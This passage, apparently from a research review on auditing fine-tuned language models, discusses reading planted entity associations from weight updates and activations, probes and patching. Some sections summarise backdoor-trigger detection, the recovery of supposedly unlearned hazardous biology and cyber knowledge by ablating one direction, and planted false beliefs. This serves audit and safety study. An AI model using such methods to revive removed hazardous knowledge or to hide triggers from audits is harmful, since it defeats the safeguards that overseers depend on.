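In "Brandvik worked in", the name comes before the point at which the model has to predict the town. An update that acts at the name changes the vector there, and a later attention head has to carry the change forward. The head transforms it on the way by its value matrix W_V and its output matrix W_O, so the score for this route is

w_b · W_O W_V ΔW x_a.

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has up to 1,024 single-head routes of this kind, plus routes that pass through several heads or through the nonlinear feed-forward layers. The direct-path score is exact, up to normalisation, only for the last matrix that writes to the stream. For an update in an early layer, it is a rough guess. Comparing the two models' activations, or copying the changed weights into the base model, would test the real route, but both methods require running the model.

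Normalisation also distorts the score. Before computing the logits, a model rescales the stream to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The investigator can fold these factors into w_b, but the rescaling depends on the whole activation, so scores for different people are hard to compare even when the ranking of towns for one person is roughly right.

When a name spans several tokens, the vector of any one token may not identify it. If the model splits Sennholt into "Senn" and "holt", a score that uses the output vector of "Senn" cannot distinguish Sennholt from Sennfeld, another fictional name. On the input side, the last token of "Brandvik" might be "vik", which many Scandinavian names share, and its embedding contains nothing about Ottilie or chemistry. The early layers combine a name's tokens into one representation, so a realistic x_a has to come from a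 *forward pass*, a run of the model on some text. A score computed this way combines weight-space evidence with activation evidence, and anyone reporting it should say so.

The closest published method to the pair score is an attack on *knowledge editing*, in which someone calculates a weight change for a stated fact and writes it directly into a few layers. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) describes the attack, which recovers the names of the edited subjects from the weight change, ΔW. It first computes the rank of ΔW, which for these edits generally equals the number of edited facts. It then places each candidate name in a generic sentence, runs the unedited model, and takes the activation at the name's last token in the shallowest edited layer. The attack treats a candidate as a likely subject if its activation fits the subspace recovered from ΔW.

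The new object of an edited fact can also be read from the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) infers it from the edited weights alone, with high reported accuracy and without the original weights or the prompt used for the edit.

These results show that weights can hold a readable association, but edits are an unusually favourable case because the editor targets one place with one fact. Gradient training on four hundred obituaries changes many matrices at once, and much of the change concerns tone and format. The adapter's rank does not indicate how many facts it learned, since an adapter with r = 8 will normally have rank 8 whether it learned one fact or several hundred.

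### Watching the directions in a running model

An investigator who cannot tell what a direction means can wait for a text that activates it. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) took the 20 strongest output directions from each of the two writing matrices in a layer, giving 40 directions per layer. They ran ordinary chat texts through the fine-tuned model and recorded the highest and lowest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. The method flags a later text if its similarity to any direction falls outside that direction's recorded range. Each flag is therefore evidence from activations, although the directions come from the weights alone.

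The newest of n comparable texts has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate of 1% or less takes around 256,000 texts.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with *backdoors*, behaviours that a secret trigger phrase switches on. In most of these models, it flagged nearly all texts containing the trigger, with a false alarm rate below 1%. For one adapter, it flagged only 27% of triggered prompts and 67% of completed answers. Zhong and Raghunathan attributed this to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary texts, and detection was much better in a rerun with different words. In three models that had undergone unlearning, the method flagged 91%, 36%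 and 95% of completed exchanges about the removed material.

The researchers also used the directions to recover some of that material. When an activation h lined up with a suspicious direction u, they replaced it with h − (h·u)u, which removes the component along u. One unlearned model regained 77% of its original score on a test of hazardous biology and 39% on the matching cybersecurity test. Some of the supposedly removed knowledge was therefore still usable, and the researchers had found the direction u from the weights alone.

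This approach is weak for Brandvik because somebody has to supply a text about her. Zhong and Raghunathan note that their audit can find only behaviours that occur in the texts they run. They searched a million transcripts on three widely used open models and had a language model summarise the texts at the extremes of each direction. For example, Qwen 2.5 had 26 directions related to emoji, while the other two models had one and two, and Qwen did use emoji more often when the researchers tested it. Many of the transcripts could reveal broad habits like this, but a million chats would probably never mention an invented chemist like Brandvik.

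The amount of training data on a subject did not predict the number of directions either. The researchers could sample the training data for one of the three models, OLMo 7B. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of it, but none of the summaries mentioned politics. The researchers suggest that data on a subject does not always change behaviour enough to leave a direction of its own.

The search can also run the other way, from the weights to the text. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, look for the subject that an adapter taught an image generator. The size of an adapter's response to an input z follows from the singular vectors:

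‖ΔW z‖² = σ₁²(v₁·z)² + σ₂²(v₂·z)² + …

Their program evolves candidate prompts to align strongly with the leading v's, which takes little compute because it generates no images. It then generates images for a short list of prompts, with and without the adapter, and keeps the prompt whose adapter images are consistent with one another and unlike the base model's. Qiu and colleagues found that closely aligned prompts were much more likely to reveal adapter-specific behaviour.

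The same approach would suit entity associations. An investigator could rank a thousand names by the size of the response and use her two hundred questions on the top few. But the method depends on the main subject of training dominating the strongest directions. In an adapter trained on obituaries, the strongest directions may encode the form of an obituary, and the link to Sennholt may be in a much weaker one.

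### Training a model to describe its own update

An investigator can train a model to interpret ΔW instead of doing it by hand. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, using a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning. They produced 4,760 small adapters, each of which made a model bring up one hidden topic when a message began with a particular code. They used 4,660 of these to train another adapter, the interpreter. At each training step they attached the interpreter to one of the altered models, asked "What topic were you trained on?", and adjusted only the interpreter's weights to make the correct answer more likely. The interpreter could not simply memorise one topic, because it had to work for thousands of different updates.

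They tested the interpreter on the remaining 100 adapters, with a language model grading each answer for similarity to the true topic on a five-point scale. In one set of tests, the interpreter averaged 4.76. Asking the altered model the same question without the interpreter averaged 1.21, and guessing from its replies to twenty ordinary questions averaged 1.38. The interpreter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character absent from its training (4.66 and 4.58, depending on the character's position).

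This is close to the Brandvik case, since ordinary questions failed but another method could recover something from the altered weights. Here, though, a known probe did recover the topic. Asking twenty questions with the secret code in front revealed about as much as the interpreter did. The topics therefore counted as recalled, but under a probe that an auditor would be unlikely to guess.

In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues trained 8,860 adapters, each on 100 news stories that expanded one headline without stating it. A new interpreter, trained on most of these adapters, recovered the headlines of held-out ones better than questioning the model directly or asking it to write a story and summarising the result. But an interpreter trained on one of the two experiments' tasks was essentially useless on the other. So an interpreter for entity links would need its own training set, probably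 thousands of models planted with different invented people and towns.

That set should include sham fine-tunes for which the correct answer is "no link". An interpreter trained only on models that have a link will presumably report one for any model. Diff Interpretation Tuning gets its answer by running the altered model with a second alteration on top, rather than by reading the numbers in ΔW directly, so it is also not purely weight-space evidence.

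### Adapters that add a single vector

Wang and colleagues trained adapters on the down-projection of a single layer. For each adapter, they collected the vectors it added to the model's activations at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair among these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value. Although the adapter had rank 64, in practice it pushed the activations along one line whatever the text was about. Extracting a vector along this line and adding it without the adapter reproduced part of the trained behaviour.

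In one entity-association task, the model learned distances and compass directions between "City 12345" and real cities, and was then tested on whether it could name the city behind the code. A vector trained from scratch and added only at the code name could teach the model this association. Some single-layer adapters could also teach it, with modest accuracy.

If an adapter adds m_a c after entity a, where c is a fixed vector and m_a a number, then

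s(a, b) ≈ m_a (w_b · c),

which is the rank-one case again. The towns come out in the same order for every person with the same sign of m_a, and anything specific to Brandvik lies in the size of m_a. An investigator who finds "Sennholt" at the top of Brandvik's list should check whether it also tops the list for Halloran, and whether the adapter responds more strongly to Brandvik than to other rare surnames.

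Even c may not resemble the answer. Wang and colleagues found that the learned vectors barely resembled differences such as the activation for "London" minus the activation for "City 12345". In a related task, where models learned what an unnamed mathematical function did, retraining with a different random seed produced a vector pointing in a very different direction. Apparently many vectors can produce the same answer once the later layers have processed them. A model can therefore recall an association whose output direction is unreadable in the vocabulary, so a blank vocabulary list is weak evidence that the association is absent.

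### How much simple statistics reveal

A cruder method uses only the sizes of the changes and ignores their directions. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, asked whether such measurements reveal the domain of the training data. He trained 36 adapters for one small model on 18 datasets from five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and stories. He then tested whether a simple classifier could identify the domain of adapters whose dataset was left out of the classifier's training. He had predicted that weights would work best, activations next and outputs worst.

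| Evidence given to the classifier | Correct domain | 95% interval, resampling whole datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes and singular values of ΔW | 42% | 19–64% |
| Activations on 200 neutral prompts | 61% | 42–81% |
| Answers to the same prompts | 64% | 42–86% |

The interval for the weight classifier's accuracy includes 20%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The classifier labelled only three of ten extra adapters with other values of the rank r correctly, and it labelled all five with r = 64 as medical. Rank affects the sizes and singular values, so the classifier's labels depended partly on a training setting.

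Weights hold at least as much information as outputs, because the model computes its outputs from them. Rane's result does not contradict this, since the features discarded every singular vector, which is where the content of an association would be. The same features also identified without error which of the 18 datasets an adapter was trained on, when the classifier had seen another adapter trained on that dataset. The result does count against the common shortcut of inferring what a model learned from the size of a weight change. An unusually large change in some layer is a trace of training, but its size is a poor guide even to the general subject.

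### A language model as the reader

A more recent idea is to print the weights as text and ask a language model what they do. According to Kundu, Takehi and colleagues at MIT (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, a frontier language model, the weights of small networks in this form. The model named the games that four networks had learned to play and the type of text three others had been trained on. Most tests had one to four attempts, with no stated grading rules and no controls for answers based on expectation rather than on the weights.

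*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the work with another model, Claude Opus 5.5, on networks most of which Kundu had trained himself. He wrote the grading rules before each experiment and made more attempts per network in most tests. He also included ten untrained networks, with "untrained" always available as an answer, and Claude recognised all ten.

In one test, Claude received two fine-tuned versions of a 270-million-parameter language model and had to say which was *sycophantic*, meaning it agreed with whatever answer the user suggested. Claude could do arithmetic on the weights but not run the models. It chose correctly in all six of its runs, whereas Astra had failed in all four of its runs. Claude's method was related to the pair score. For each attention head, it multiplied token vectors through W_V and W_O and measured how strongly the head raised the same token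 it had read, which amounts to a path score with a and b equal. In one model, the late heads copied the answer labels (A to D and 1 to 4) much more strongly than they copied random tokens.

Kundu cautions that the six successes in six attempts are closer to three in three as evidence, because there were only three pairs of models and both attempts on each pair named the same head. Guessing would produce three successes in three one time in eight. He had also supplied the token vectors and vocabulary that made this method possible, and it is unclear whether Astra had them.

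Claude did poorly when asked what data a model was trained on. Kundu gave it only the middle layers of three character-level models, one trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Latin letters, and one on English. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs. It had measured a larger effective alphabet in the Python model, which was close to the right clue, but explained it away. With networks trained on simple control tasks, 47 of 56 answers named whichever well-known benchmark had the same number of inputs and outputs, although Kundu had padded the networks so that these numbers carried no information. In the second version of that test, all seven responses that noticed the padding were right, and all 21 that missed it were wrong.

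These failures matter for entity associations because "Where did this chemist work?" is a question about training data. A language model that sees ΔW, knows that Brandvik was a chemist and finds no clear signal may well answer "Vienna" and support it with an argument from the numbers. Testing on untrained networks does not reveal this habit, since Claude rejected every one of them and still fell back on expectation for the trained ones. Kundu used a better check for the game-playing networks, measuring how often the reader gives the same answer for the wrong network. If the reader answers "Sennholt" for the shams as well, the answer does not come from the Brandvik texts.

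### Naming the pair before looking

Suppose the investigator scores Brandvik against 200 towns and Sennholt comes first. If she had written down "Sennholt" beforehand, and it was no more likely than the other towns to score well for unrelated reasons, chance would produce this result one time in 200. If she chose Sennholt only after seeing the scores, its first place is not evidence of an association, because some town always comes first.

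Most real analyses fall somewhere in between. She might name Sennholt in advance and then look in every layer. A 32-layer model has 64 matrices that write to the residual stream, each with its own ranking of the 200 towns. If the rankings were independent, Sennholt would top at least one of them by chance with probability

1 − (199/200)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.27.

Trying raw and adjusted scores, both ends of the vocabulary list and a few versions of x_a raises this further. She can correct for this by choosing one score in advance, such as the sum over a stated range of layers, or by running the whole search on the shams too. By chance, the real model's best score would exceed the best score of each of 19 comparable shams one time in 20, however many layers she searched. To claim one in 200, she would need 199 shams.

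An auditor with an unfamiliar model does not know in advance which pair of names to test and has to take the top-ranked pair from the list. The list can then only suggest candidates. The evidence has to come from a test that was not used to choose the pair, such as comparing the log-probability of a sentence linking the two names with that of matched false sentences. Checking neighbouring layers of the same model gives much weaker evidence, because training changed those layers together.

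### Controls for a weight reading

For the Brandvik model, good sham texts mention Brandvik and Sennholt as often as the original texts do, but never together. They place her in various other towns and place other chemists in Sennholt. If the sham texts left out both names, any model that had read "Sennholt" four hundred times would score higher than the control, whether or not it had learned to associate the town with Brandvik.

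Both the real and the sham models need several random seeds, which should vary the order of the training texts as well as the adapter's starting values. With five real models and five shams, every real score would exceed every sham score by chance one time in 252. Wang and colleagues' vectors differed a lot between seeds, so the investigator should score each model separately and then compare the scores. Averaging the ΔWs first could cancel the signal she wants to measure.

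The towns on the candidate list have to be comparable too. The score is proportional to the length of w_b, so a token with a vector twice as long gets scores twice as large, whether positive or negative. Vector length varies with how common a token is, and an invented name like Sennholt is probably made up of rare tokens. If the other candidates are Vienna, Leipzig and Paris, Sennholt may therefore rank first or last for reasons unrelated to Brandvik. Better candidates are other invented towns that appear equally often in the fine-tuning data and whose names have the same number of tokens, of similar frequency in ordinary text. The person's name needs a similar comparison. If Sennholt scores just as high with ten other rare surnames, the update has not linked it to Brandvik in particular.

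Permuting the hidden units checks the calculation. If she reorders the units of a feed-forward block the same way in both models, the pair scores should not change, apart from rounding. If they change by more than that, the code has a mistake. If someone has reordered the units in only the fine-tuned model, she has to match them up between the two models before subtracting.

Passing this check is weak evidence that the reading is right. When Kundu permuted the hidden units of his game-playing networks, Claude read them about as well as it had read the originals, getting 6 of 8 correct compared with 14 of 20. He concluded that the control was nearly trivial, because Claude read the weights by row and column, and reordering leaves the same values in each row and column. He suggests instead changing what the inputs or outputs stand for, or retraining with another seed. The equivalent for the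 pair score is to repeatedly shuffle the output vectors among towns of matched frequency, recomputing the ranking each time. Sennholt should lose its place in the ranking when its name is attached to another town's vector.

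## Reading activations and testing whether the association can be used

A weight score such as s(a, b) predicts what an update would do along one path through the model. Running the model shows the combined effect of every path, and lets an investigator change an activation partway through and see how the answer changes. This kind of intervention is needed to show that an association is usable, because reading activations can establish at most that it is readable.

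### Differences on unrelated text

One method of reading activations needs no text about Brandvik at all. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text and subtracted the activations in the middle layer. At the jth token, the difference is

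δⱼ = hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(base).

For each of the first five tokens, they averaged δⱼ over all the samples. The parts that vary from text to text mostly cancel, leaving a constant offset that the fine-tuned model adds regardless of the input.

They decoded this average in two ways. The *logit lens* treats the vector as the last layer's output and lists the tokens with the highest logits, much as one decodes a singular vector of ΔW. *Patchscope* inserts a scaled copy of the vector into a prompt that pairs each token with itself, so the model tends to continue by naming what the vector represents. Patchscope worked better. Depending on the model and the kind of training, 20% to 80% of its top 20 tokens concerned the subject of the fine-tuning.

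The researchers also used the average for *steering*, adding a multiple of a vector to the model's activations while it writes. They steered the fine-tuned models on 20 ordinary chat prompts, using the largest multiple that kept the answers coherent. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on false facts about baking produced the title of a cake-baking method.

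To measure how much this evidence reveals, they gave it to an agent based on OpenAI's language model GPT-5. The agent could also send five prompts to both models before describing what the fine-tuning had been for. A second language model graded the description from 1 to 5, where a 2 roughly means that the agent found the general subject. The agent earned at least a 2 for 91% of the 33 fine-tuned models and at least a 4 for 30%. An agent with fifty prompts but no activation evidence earned at least a 2 for 39% and at least a 4 for 1%.

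Twenty of the 33 models had learned false facts. For these models, a grade of 2 required identifying only the topic, while higher grades required particular facts, such as baking a cake at 450 degrees. The drop from 91% to 30% therefore roughly reflects the difference between identifying the topic and identifying what the model had learned about it.

The limitation is more serious for Brandvik. All four hundred texts mention both her and Sennholt, so pieces of both names could well appear among the top tokens. But good sham texts mention the two names just as often, so the sham model's list should look much the same. An average over unrelated text can greatly help an auditor choose which names to ask about, but it contains little evidence about who belongs with which town. Steered text might contain that evidence. If the steered fine-tuned model writes letters that place Brandvik in Sennholt,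 and the steered sham models place her elsewhere, steering has revealed the association between them.

Minder and colleagues think that the constant push is a form of overfitting. When every training text shares a subject, a model can improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they reset the fine-tuned model's activation along δ to the base model's value:

h′ = h(fine-tuned) − ddᵀ(h(fine-tuned) − h(base)), where d = δ/‖δ‖.

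This made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as overfitting would imply. The result for the third was unclear because any similar replacement did some harm.

If overfitting is the cause, more varied training data should weaken the signal. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning texts and added ordinary web text. Adding one web text for every ten fine-tuning texts reduced the signal considerably, and with equal amounts no agent averaged above a 2. In one of the three models, the added text also weakened the model's learning of the false facts. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace. A firm that mixed its obituaries with general text could therefore leave no signal that this method can detect.

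### Equal behaviour, unequal readability

Szablewski and colleagues also tested mixing, but their results were less consistent. They used an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, on model organisms matched for how often they showed a quirk. They made eight comparisons between training on quirk data alone and training on equal parts of quirk data and unrelated data. Mixing made the quirk substantially harder to identify in two comparisons, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

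Part of the disagreement may come from the matching, because Minder and colleagues let the strength of the false facts vary. Some of the signal they lost could therefore reflect weaker learning. That can't explain all of it, because two of their three models lost much less of the false facts than the third. The two studies also differed in the behaviours they planted and in most of their reading methods.

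How a model learned the quirk had a larger effect on the oracle's accuracy. Szablewski and colleagues trained "student" models on replies written by "teacher" models that already had a quirk, with each student built on a different base model from its teacher. The students showed the quirk about as often as their teachers, but the oracle was right only 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for directly trained models. It was right 5.6% of the time for students whose teachers had been trained on preferences between pairs of answers. The researchers suggest that the original training data has an unnatural style that makes directly trained models easier to read, whereas students learn only from their teachers' ordinary replies.

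Two models could answer questions about Brandvik identically while the same method detects a clear signal in one and nothing in the other. Changing the order of the training data made little difference in this study, so at least some of the variation between training methods is probably more than noise. However, the researchers repeated the training for only one quirk.

Access to the base model matters here too, since the methods of Szablewski and colleagues generally did worse without it. But the reference model may not have to be an exact match. Minder and colleagues also compared fine-tuned chat models with versions from before any chat training, and their agent did about as well as it did with the exact match.

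### Scoring answers from the inside

An average difference shows what fine-tuning changed most. To ask about one particular link, an investigator can train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that computes

score = w·h + b

from an activation h. Training chooses the vector w and the number b so that the score is high when the activation has some property and low when it doesn't.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used such probes to ask whether models encode more facts than their outputs show. The comparison is fair only if the same definition of knowledge applies to both. They took a question with a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and any method that gives each answer a score. The model's knowledge under that method is

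K = (correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–wrong pairs).

Three *external* scores used only output probabilities: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was right. The *internal* score came from a linear probe on the activations after the model had read the question and a candidate answer. The probe's training data came from separate questions, mostly ones that the model could answer. The model's own correct answer served as the positive example, and a wrong answer that it had also produced served as the negative one.

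One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. (BMW has an engine called the B58.) Two of the six candidate answers were correct and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, the "True" score in five, the answer's probability in three, and the length-adjusted probability in two.

Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe beat the best external score in every combination of model and subject. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

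The most relevant result for Brandvik is that in 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 sampled answers to that question. The researchers added the true answer to the sampled answers when it was missing. The figure fell to 7.2% when they also required the true answer's probability to be below 1% and no other correct wording to appear.

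The result is more surprising if there were many distinct wrong answers. A true answer with a random score would rank first 9% of the time against ten wrong answers, but only 1% of the time against a hundred. With 1,000 samples on hard questions, the lists were probably long. The probe's training also counts in favour of the result, because the positive examples were the answers that the model was most inclined to give. Any bias towards likely answers would therefore have worked against an answer that the model never gave.

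Still, the probe only identified a true answer that the researchers had supplied; the model did not generate it. An auditor can therefore use this method only with a list of candidate answers, such as fifty towns. Behavioural tests can also recover some of these facts. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as an advantage over every possible external score, but in practice they could compare only three. The "True" score, which comes from asking the model whether an answer is right, did better than the two answer probabilities in every setting, so asking this question recovers some facts that sampling misses.

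The facts in this study also came from the models' original training, so there were no sham models to compare. The equivalent test for Brandvik would score "Sennholt" and 49 comparable towns after the same question in the fine-tuned model, the base model and the shams.

### Probes that learn the answer themselves

A probe can succeed because it learned the answer during its own training. If activations have 4,096 coordinates, a linear classifier can split up to 4,097 activations into any two groups, provided they are in general position (roughly, not unluckily aligned). Suppose the investigator trains a probe on a thousand chemists, including Brandvik, labelled by whether they worked in Sennholt. The probe will give the right answer for her whether or not the model has stored it, because her name's activation differs from everyone else's.

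In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word a random label, trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels, and compared its accuracy with that on the real task. The model cannot have stored the random labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them during its own training. A probe that scored 95% on the real task and 90% on the random one would reveal very little about the model.

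Towns in a set of invented biographies are arbitrary labels, so memorisation is a particular danger. The safest remedy is to leave Brandvik out of the probe's training. Gekhman and colleagues' definition requires this by excluding any score fitted on the fact in question. This condition rules out a probe that only learns a separate category for each town, because it would need examples for Sennholt. A probe that judges whether a proposed answer is correct can learn from other chemists and then apply the same w to Brandvik.

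### What word vectors already contain

Even a probe trained without Brandvik could succeed by using information much simpler than a stored fact. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested this with static word vectors. A static vector summarises which other words a word tends to appear near. Each word has only one vector, whatever the context, and no network processes the text.

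Earlier researchers decoded the locations of places and the death years of historical figures from Llama-2's activations, and took this as evidence of an internal model of the world. Barenholtz repeated the analysis on nearly 40,000 places and about as many people. The measure is R², the share of the variation the decoder explains.

| Input to the decoder | Coordinates of places | Year of death |
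|---|---|---|
| Average of the static vectors for the words in the name | 0.50–0.59 | 0.42–0.57 |
| One static vector for the whole Wikipedia entity | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The rows use somewhat different sets of names. On the names that had an entity vector, Llama-2-7B scored 0.89 to 0.90 for places and 0.82 for years. Its median error was 758 km, compared with 2,448 km for the entity vectors. But most of the information every decoder recovered was coarse. When Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything the country or century could predict, R² fell to 0.01 or less.

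An investigator could make the same mistake with Brandvik. A probe might score northern European towns higher just because her surname looks Scandinavian. If the other 49 candidates are in Spain and Brazil, Sennholt will rank first even without fine-tuning. Using candidates with similar-looking names from the same invented region removes this advantage, and testing the base model and the shams shows whether any of it remains.

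This objection weakens a claim about a world model more than a claim about a stored link. An entity association may be only a learned connection between two names, and the investigator doesn't need to claim more than that. Ordinary text doesn't connect two invented names, so static vectors trained on it cannot contain the link. If static vectors trained on the four hundred letters and obituaries did contain it, that would confirm only that those texts teach the link.

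Fine-tuning can also change the property that a probe measures. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on documents about invented companies and products, and found that the models began to treat unrelated fictional things as real. In a sentence-completion test, one model, Qwen3-14B, gave the fictional Tyrell Corporation a 3% probability of being real before this training and an average of 53% afterwards.

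Real and made-up things also became harder to separate with linear probes for truth, mainly because real things lost credibility, falling from 76% to 60%. Made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. In the completion test, by contrast, made-up things gained credibility. The probes also became less reliable. The chance that a probe fitted on the original Qwen3-14B would rank a statement about something real above one about something made-up fell from 84% to 65% after this training.

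A truth probe may give "Brandvik worked in Sennholt" a higher score after fine-tuning because the model now accepts claims about invented people more readily in general. Comparing the sentence with ones that place her in other towns, and refitting the probe on the fine-tuned model, would help rule this out.

### Copying a state from one layer to another

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, the investigator has to change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes. Dai and colleagues call their version of this *self-patching*. One example involves the two-step question "Which drug targets the genes or proteins that are expressed in embryo?" and two layers, a source and a target.

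1. Run the model on the question and save the activations at "embryo" in the source layer.
2. Run the same question again and, at the target layer, replace the activations at "embryo" with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish the computation and produce an answer.
4. Compare the answer with the correct one, then repeat the procedure for every other pair of layers.

Qwen-2.5-7B, the model in their best-known comparison, has 28 layers and therefore 784 pairs of source and target layers. In 28 of these pairs the source and target are the same layer, so nothing changes, which leaves 756 real interventions.

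This search produced the rise in two-step accuracy described earlier, from 12.4% to 50.4%. The most effective copies came from early or late layers and went into middle ones. Copies into the last layers didn't help. Dai and colleagues explain this as *knowledge–circuit misalignment*. In their account, fine-tuning stores a new fact in layers that are good enough for direct recall, but the model combines facts in its middle layers, where the new fact is not available in a usable form.

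The scoring behind the 50.4% was lenient, because a question counted as recovered if any pair of layers produced the correct answer. If each of the 756 copies independently had a one in a thousand chance of producing the right drug by luck, at least one would succeed for 53% of the questions. The real effect of luck is smaller because neighbouring pairs of layers behave alike. But without the answer key, nobody would know which of the 784 outputs to believe.

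The researchers tried to measure the effect of luck by copying in the activation of an unrelated entity, which gave 19.4%. This control used only 28 attempts, one per layer, so part of the gap between 19.4% and 50.4% comes from the wider search used in self-patching. A prompt that asked the model to reason in two steps gave 39.0%, with no intervention and no answer key. A better prompt alone may therefore have recovered much of what self-patching did.

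Two other results are harder to attribute to the search. In about 500 runs where Qwen-2.5-7B had learned the facts but never answered the two-step question, copying at the entity's name recovered 64% of the answers, compared with 14% at a random position. The researchers also trained new models with an extra objective that pulled the entity's activation in a middle layer towards its activation in a later layer. They chose the two layers in a pilot on one model and used the same relative depths in the others. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which was not used in the pilot, accuracy on the two-step questions rose from 8.5% to 16.6% without any patching. This supports the explanation, though the gain is much smaller than the gain obtained with the answer key.

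These models could recall the facts when asked directly, which the Brandvik model cannot do. To test whether its association is usable, the investigator could choose one pair of layers using facts about other chemists from the same training, then apply that pair once to "Where did Brandvik work?" If the model now answers Sennholt, and the shams do not, the association is usable and her probe battery missed it.

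### Running the base model with some of the new weights

When an investigator overwrites an activation, she also erases whatever the model had already computed at that point. This makes it hard to tell whether a layer retrieves a fact or only passes it along. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, avoid the problem by changing weights instead. They run the base model, but for chosen matrices and chosen tokens they substitute the fine-tuned weights. The weights in use for matrix c at token t are

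W_c(t) = W_c(base) + γ_c(t) ΔW_c,

where γ_c(t) is 1 if they make the substitution and 0 if they do not. Later tokens can still read, through attention, whatever the fine-tuned weights computed at an earlier one.

One study fine-tuned four models on 1,000 invented facts about films and co-stars, with about ten texts for each fact. Each prompt named one actor, and the model had to complete the sentence with another. An answer counted as correct if the right token was among the five most likely. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token of the prompt nearly restored the accuracy of the full fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere except at those two places brought accuracy close to zero.

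Nief and colleagues conclude that the models could recall a fact in two ways. The new weights could add information about the co-star when the model read the first actor's name, or they could retrieve it just before the answer. For some models and sentences one way was enough, while others needed both. Retrieval just before the answer depended on attention that the model could learn from similar examples about other actors, and on feed-forward weights in the final layers that it could learn only from the facts themselves.

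These models recalled their facts, so the study did not look for an association that the model's behaviour does not show. But the same tool could locate such a failure. Suppose the base model answers "Sennholt" when the investigator adds the new weights only at Brandvik's name, while the complete fine-tuned model answers "Vienna". The update would then contain both the association and something that suppresses it. A report should describe this association as usable in a hybrid of the two models.

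Nutter and colleagues use "grafting" for a simpler operation. They train an adapter on a model as it was before chat training, then add the adapter's whole update to the finished chat model. In Qwen3-14B, five false claims planted this way scored 82 out of 100 for belief, compared with 93 when the researchers trained the chat model directly. An update trained with one set of weights can therefore carry an association into a different set.

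An investigator could graft the Brandvik update onto a closely related model and ask it the usual questions. If that model answers "Sennholt", the update contains the association, and something in the original model's other weights prevents its recall. If it doesn't, she has learned little, because grafting can itself weaken trained behaviour. In another experiment by Nutter and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed its trained behaviours much less strongly after grafting than after direct training (42.5 compared with 74.6 on a 100-point scale).

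### When the intervention supplies the answer

Some interventions would make any model say "Sennholt" because they put the answer into the model. The base model will probably name the town too if the investigator copies in an activation from a prompt that contains the town's name, adds Sennholt's output vector to the last layer, or trains a steering vector until the answer comes out.

Self-patching copies only what the same model computed from the same question, so the activation adds no new information, but the choice of layers can. Picking one town out of fifty takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, and picking one intervention out of 756 provides up to 9.6 bits. If the 756 outputs included every town on the list, an investigator who knew the answer could always find a pair of layers that produced it.

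The table sets out the most that each test could establish for Brandvik, and the way in which the answer could leak in.

| Test | Most it can establish | How the answer could leak in |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding average activation differences | A trace, and the names involved | A reader who expects Sennholt picks it out of a long list |
| Linear probe on a question and candidate answers | A readable association | The probe's training included Brandvik, or Sennholt differs in form from the other candidates |
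| Steering with average differences | A usable association | The investigator sets the strength by looking for Sennholt |
| Self-patching | A usable association | She chooses the layers after seeing the answers |
| Weight grafting | A usable association, and where the update acts | She chooses the weights after seeing the answers |

Minder and colleagues' steering method is fairly safe in this respect, because they derive the vector from unrelated text and set its strength only by whether the output is coherent.

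For the other interventions, the investigator can repeat the search with different targets, looking for a pair of layers that makes the model answer "Vienna", then a pair for each of the other towns. If she can find a pair for most of them, finding one for Sennholt is not evidence of the association. If Sennholt is the only town that any pair produces, she should run the same search on the shams. A sham that also answers "Sennholt" would show that the intervention brings out a frequent name from the training texts, whoever the question is about.

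## Searching the model's behaviour and bounding what the search missed

To establish a mismatch, an investigator needs evidence from weights or activations that the model holds the association, and evidence that no behavioural probe brings Sennholt out. Two hundred versions of one question are weak evidence for the second claim. A better search begins with prompts that nearly reproduce the training texts and moves away from them in steps, so that each failure counts against a particular explanation. The investigator can then work out how likely an answer could be and still not appear in her search.

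### A probe battery in eight steps

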